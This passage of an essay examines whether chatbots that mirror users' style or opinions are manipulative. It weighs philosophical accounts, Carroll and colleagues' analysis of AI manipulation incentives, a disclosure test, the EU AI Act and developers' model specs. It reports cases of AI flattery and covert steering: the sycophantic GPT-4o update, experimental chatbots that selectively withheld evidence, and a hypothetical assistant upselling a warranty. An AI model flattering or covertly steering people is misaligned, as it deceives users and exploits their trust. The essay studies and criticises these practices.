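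Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. The salesman would have used the same flattery whether or not it told the buyer anything useful about the car. Klenk later dropped the word "careless" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan very carefully. Klenk now calls this the indifference view.

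This account covers the guilt trip, but it is very broad. It implies that parents who get a small child to bed by any method that works are manipulating the child, because they chose the method for its effect. Klenk accepts this, but he uses "manipulation" as a neutral term, so he is not calling them bad parents. On this usage, we need a separate argument to show whether a case of manipulation is wrong.

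### Five cases

The table applies these accounts to five kinds of mirroring, on the assumption that being copied makes people slightly warmer to the copier, as the favorable studies suggest. It uses the loose version of the bypassing-reason account and Noggle's 1996 account.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Causing faulty beliefs or feelings | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
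| A friend copies you unawares | No | Yes | No | No |
| A salesperson copies you, as her employer trained her to | Yes | Yes | Depends on what she believes | Yes |
| A chatbot mirrors you as a by-product of training | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A company tunes a chatbot to mirror you for sales or engagement | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the company believes | Yes |
| A chatbot matches your tone because you asked | No | Perhaps | No | No |

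The friend is a good test of the accounts, because nearly everyone would say that she is not manipulating you. Her copying gives you no reason to like her more, so if any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, she manipulates you every time she picks up one of your phrases. The natural solution is to require intent. The encyclopedia quotes Jason Hanna's suggestion that manipulation involves intentionally using non-rational means that make the other person's deliberation worse. Under that definition, neither the friend nor a chatbot that mirrors as a by-product is manipulating you.

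Noggle's 1996 account gives a less stable verdict on the salesperson than the others do, because the verdict depends on what she believes. Suppose she thinks a coat suits the customer and copies her posture to put her at ease. By the salesperson's own standards, the customer's good feeling is appropriate, so this isn't manipulation. If she thinks the coat is badly made and hopes the warmth will keep the customer from examining the seams, she is manipulating the customer, though an observer would see the same gestures. This seems reasonable for individuals but awkward for companies, whose managers often sincerely believe that everyone would benefit from their product. The more firmly they believe it, the harder it is to accuse them of manipulation. The objective version of the account avoids this problem because its verdict depends on whether the customer's trust is in fact undue.

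The by-product chatbot and the tuned chatbot can produce identical sentences, so a user could not tell them apart. They differ in why they mirror the user. On Klenk's account, mirroring is manipulative only if someone wants users to do or feel something and uses mirroring to bring it about. Nobody does this when a model simply continues a text in the style it began in. But if a company discovers that mirroring keeps users talking and leaves it in place for that reason, it has adopted the by-product as a method, and it is hard to see why it matters that the company didn't put it there. The instruction in ChatGPT's old system prompt to match the user's "vibe" falls between the two cases, since it was deliberate but its purpose could have been courtesy, engagement or both.

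When users ask for a matching tone, mirroring is clearly not manipulation on most accounts, because they know about the influence and have a reason to want it. The exception is the loose version of bypassing reason, since the resulting warmth may still affect the user in ways she doesn't think about. Asking for a tone also doesn't mean agreeing to its use in persuasion, as when someone asks a shopping assistant to "talk like a friend" and it uses the friendly tone to sell her an extended warranty.

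The accounts also differ in how much the experimental evidence matters. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it succeeds. On their account, if people don't respond to a mirroring chatbot, as Brandt and Wang's results suggest they may not, its developer has at most attempted to manipulate them. Klenk's definition concerns the influencer's conduct, so a company that tunes a chatbot this way acts manipulatively even if the tuning has no effect on users.

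### Can a chatbot manipulate without meaning to?

On three of the four accounts, whether the by-product chatbot is manipulative depends on intentions that a language model may not have. The encyclopedia gives a similar example, an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps those that hold people's attention. The website could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

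Some philosophers respond that manipulation needs no intention. Others accept that it does and conclude that machines cannot manipulate. There are also positions in between. Some hold that machines manipulate in a looser sense, some that they manipulate if nothing in their design shows concern for how they influence people, and some that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. Marcia Baron takes a view similar to the last one about humans, arguing that people can manipulate without being aware of it if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it.

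*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides the question into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by diagramming the system's decisions, what those decisions affect, and the reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through someone's feelings, the system has an incentive to affect those feelings.

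This separates the two main stages of chatbot training. In pretraining, no reader reacts to the model's predictions, so readers' feelings don't affect its training. Learning to continue a slangy conversation in slang therefore teaches the model nothing about pleasing people. When people rate its answers, each answer affects the rater's impression, which affects the rating and therefore the reward. Carroll and colleagues think that systems trained this way probably have an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulative ones. They suggest that this incentive may explain why chatbots often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

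So the incentive to manipulate may be stronger for opinion mirroring than for style mirroring. This is an inference, but it fits the finding that models match their users' function words less closely after instruction tuning, and OpenAI's belief that thumbs-up ratings can favor agreeable answers. However, raters may also reward a matching tone that the usual measures of style miss.

An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which they define without reference to consciousness. A system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior will affect some objective. One possible test, which they take from other researchers, is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A chatbot that mirrors because it is continuing a text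 would presumably keep mirroring a user even if the user bought less as a result. A system that tracked each customer's purchases and stopped mirroring whenever sales fell would look much more like it was planning.

Carroll and colleagues also discuss Hal Ashton's definition of intent, which requires that the system can observe whether the result occurred. By this standard, a chatbot that never learns whether the customer bought the coat can't intend the sale, but the company can, since it has the sales figures. In that case, the company is using the chatbot to carry out its own plan. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

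In both chatbot cases, then, the developer is open to blame, but for different reasons. A company that tunes a chatbot to mirror customers for profit intends to influence them, while one whose chatbot mirrors them as a by-product is at most negligent. How negligent depends on what it knew about the effects and how easily it could have tested for them. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether a language model has intentions of its own.

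Carroll and colleagues quote a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Harm is hard to measure this way because, as in experiments on mimicry, the result depends on the comparison chosen. A chatbot that mirrors its user may be a benefit compared with one that gives stiff, formal answers. The easiest comparison is with what the user was like before the conversation, but it means counting any significant change as harmful, which is already wrong for a news service, since news is supposed to change what people believe. It also misses the likeliest harm of opinion mirroring, that people keep views that better information would have changed. In Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars, users of the one-sided chatbots who kept their opinions would count as unharmed.

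### The disclosure test

One way to identify manipulation is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. This test builds on an observation by Susser and colleagues that people are influenced all the time but don't feel constantly manipulated, because they can usually notice an influence and take it into account. A customer who knows that a shop assistant earns a commission can discount the assistant's praise of a coat. But if an influence works only while the customer doesn't know about it, the customer has no opportunity to discount it, and the influencer relies on this. The philosopher Alan Strudler considers it sufficient for manipulation that someone changes a person's behavior by a process that works only because the person is unaware of it.

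The test is attractive for chatbots because researchers could run it. They could show some users a notice such as "This assistant matches your writing style because people tend to find that more pleasant" and check whether the mirroring still influenced them. Chatbots that match a user's tone on request should pass, and so should the waitress in Van Baaren's study, whose customers could hear her repeating their order.

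The evidence is mixed on whether mimicry that people usually don't notice passes the test. Kulesza's 2016 experiments gave conflicting results on whether knowing about the effect removes it. In the 2008 study by Bailenson and colleagues, people who caught a character copying them trusted it less but did not, on the whole, agree with it less. Such mimicry might therefore fail the test for trust but pass it for persuasion.

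A more basic objection is that knowledge can also spoil influences that nobody would call manipulative, some of which may simply be tactful. If you point out to a friend that she laughs the way you do, both of you may become self-conscious and less at ease with each other. To help a shy guest talk, a host might seat him next to someone who shares his hobby, but the guest might withdraw if he knew the reason. The encyclopedia describes Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation and deception are often harmless and sometimes valuable, notably in the early stages of love. Courtship would go badly if each person had to explain the purpose of every remark.

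If the effect of mimicry disappears once people understand it, that doesn't show they rejected the influence. In Kulesza's interview experiment, the effect disappeared partly because informed students were warmer to the interviewer who didn't copy them.

Klenk objects that an influence can pass the test and still be manipulative. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing, who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how and why advertisers have targeted her, and she does her best to ignore the advertisements. Even so, she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the case is worse because her knowledge doesn't protect her.

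A better test may be whether people who knew about the influence would accept it. Carroll and colleagues similarly hold that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded. Your friend's copying passes this test, even if mentioning it spoils the moment, because you don't mind it. Many customers would mind if a salesperson had copied them on her employer's instructions. Zaire minds too, so her case rightly fails. Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion when people know about an influence but don't accept it. That seems wrong for Zaire, who can still do whatever she likes.

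Asking users whether they accept the mirroring also has problems. They will disagree about a chatbot that copies their tone to keep them as customers, and some will think it no worse than background music in a shop. The mirroring may also affect their answers, since people who have warmed to a chatbot are likely to be more forgiving. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people in advance how they want a recommendation system to affect them, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of what happened. This would show when the two answers differ, but not which one to believe.

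It also matters what the company discloses. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns people of manipulative tactics during a conversation, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user. A company that admits to mirroring but not to its sales target is still hiding its objective, as in the imaginary notice about finding the style "more pleasant". If a company tuned its chatbot for sales, an honest notice would say that customers tend to buy more when the assistant sounds like them.

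### Courtesy and its limits

The best defense of mirroring is that good speakers adapt to their listeners. A doctor who says "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction" to a patient who has just used the simpler term is being considerate and easy to understand. People do much the same when they reuse the words of a child or a non-native speaker. A chatbot would not be more honest if it answered a frightened teenager's misspelled message in formal legal prose.

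A chatbot also can't avoid having a style. If it doesn't match the user, it matches someone else's idea of a good default, which also affects how people respond. Defenders of "nudges", changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding anything, make a similar point. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. The encyclopedia's reply is that an unavoidable influence isn't a license to use it deliberately. Passengers on a packed subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse someone who bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. This is a good reply to the case for the tuned chatbot, but it doesn't apply to a company that chooses a matching style because users understand it better.

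Some philosophers would go further and say that adapting to people is manipulative but usually fine. Shlomo Cohen counts many of the small maneuvers that relieve social awkwardness as manipulation, and so denies that manipulation is typically bad. A more common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it. On either view, calling mirroring manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Susser and colleagues argue that the wrong is a loss of autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their work, argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. If so, whether a particular technology reduces autonomy has to be tested, and the studies of chatbots that copy their users' style haven't tested it.

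Critics of mirroring chatbots can accept all this and still object that "courtesy" poorly describes what companies do. A waitress slowly learns what her customers like and forgets much of it, while a company can compare thousands of conversations and use whatever sells with every customer at once. This scale doesn't make any single conversation more manipulative, or a tiny influence on each person any larger, but it does make abuses harder to see. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that a company that gives each customer a different experience may not be able to monitor all of those experiences. Users can't easily compare what they were told either, because no two have the same conversation.

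The company's commercial interest is a stronger reply. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Customers expect a salesperson to want a sale, and make allowances for it. People who ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to refinance their house probably expect something closer to advice. Mirroring that would be ordinary salesmanship in a shop could therefore violate the terms of their relationship with the chatbot. How serious this is depends on what the company has at stake in the answer. A subscription service that mirrors its users to keep them paying wrongs them less than one that earns a commission on the mortgage.

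The defense from courtesy fails most clearly for opinion mirroring. Politeness may require a speaker to choose her words with care, but it doesn't require her to believe what the listener believes. Sun and Wang's one-sided chatbots meet the conditions of nearly every account. Users didn't know that the chatbot was withholding half of the evidence. The designers knew that the picture was incomplete, so it fell short by their own standards. And they had set the chatbot to choose facts by what the user already thought, not by what gave the user good reasons. (The experiment was studying this behavior, so it isn't an accusation against the researchers. A company that did the same would have no such excuse.)

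Only the strict version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason has trouble with this case, because the facts were true and users thought about them. Carroll and colleagues use a comparable example, in which someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane tells you only about recent crashes, all of them real. The influencer engages your reason but gives it a misleading selection of facts, which suggests that "bypassing reason" is not quite the right description of manipulation.

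### What the law prohibits

In the European Union, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned certain subliminal, manipulative and deceptive AI techniques since February 2025. The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), first published that February, with a later text dated July 29. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, the ban applies only if all four conditions in the table hold and there is also a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm. The right-hand column applies the conditions to a chatbot that a company has tuned to copy its customers' style.

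| Condition | Style mirroring for sales |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, puts into service or uses the system | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Possibly |
| These aim to distort behavior materially, or do so, by appreciably impairing informed decisions | Doubtful |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Rarely |

The second condition is the easiest of the contested ones to meet. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence, and our tendency to warm to people who sound like us could be one of these. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defines that intent functionally, much as Carroll and colleagues do. The Commission interprets the condition more broadly,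 so the ban can apply even if the provider meant no harm, unless the manipulation was incidental and the provider took suitable steps to prevent it. A company could not escape the ban just by showing that its chatbot's mirroring was a by-product of training.

Disclosing a technique doesn't guarantee that it is lawful either. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. In this respect the law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues. Still, the law firm Wiggin lists transparency and the user's consent among the factors that separate lawful persuasion from manipulation, along with whether the system's design undermines autonomy and whether it complies with other laws.

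Style mirroring on its own would almost certainly not meet the last two conditions. A material distortion has to go beyond lawful persuasion and substantially affect people's behavior, but studies of copying words have found small effects or none. The harm also has to be significant, whether it is financial, physical or psychological. The Commission's examples of acceptable practice include a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while taking care not to recommend too many depressing ones. A chatbot that picks up its user's slang seems no more dangerous than this service.

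A mirroring chatbot could meet the conditions if it also did something worse. When the Commission assesses harm, it considers scale, duration, cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected. A chatbot that echoed a despairing user's view of himself for months and encouraged him to hurt himself could well meet the conditions, but the echoed opinions and the encouragement would matter much more than the style. A neighboring provision, Article 5(1)(b), bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities toward expensive medical products, which would break the rule whatever its tone.

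Consumer law may be a more practical limit on mirroring used to sell things. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, regulators need only show that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision to buy, not that it actually distorted anyone's behavior. They must still show that the practice is unfair, and the average-consumer test is awkward to apply to a chatbot that speaks to each customer differently.

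### What developers ask of their models

Developers' own rules are easier to break, because a violation doesn't require significant harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. According to The Decoder, the February 2025 version said that the assistant should not be "a sponge that doles out praise". That version also told the assistant not to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant viewpoints. A chatbot like Sun and Wang's would break these rules, but one that wrote "lowkey" back to a user who had written it would not.

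Two months after that version appeared, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users, so a written rule does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI has since measured how consistently its models comply with the whole Spec, including its provisions on personality and tone. It reports compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are the company's own tests, and the overall rates do not show how often a model broke the rules on manipulation.

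Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and not to flatter them or try to increase their engagement or reliance for its own sake. It allows Claude to adapt its tone to the setting. It also includes a form of the disclosure test, which treats Claude's discomfort with disclosing an influence as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test depends on whether the influencer is willing to be open, not on whether the influence would still work once disclosed. The host at the dinner party would probably admit to the seating plan if the guest asked, so the test avoids the objection about tact.

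Both companies' rules allow a chatbot to mirror a user's style when that helps her, but mirroring meant to keep her talking or buying would be hard to defend under them. However, the rules mainly govern what the model does in a conversation. A developer could train several versions of a chatbot that all follow the rules, then release the one whose tone keeps the most subscribers. No single reply would be manipulative under those rules, even though the company had chosen the tone for its effect on users.
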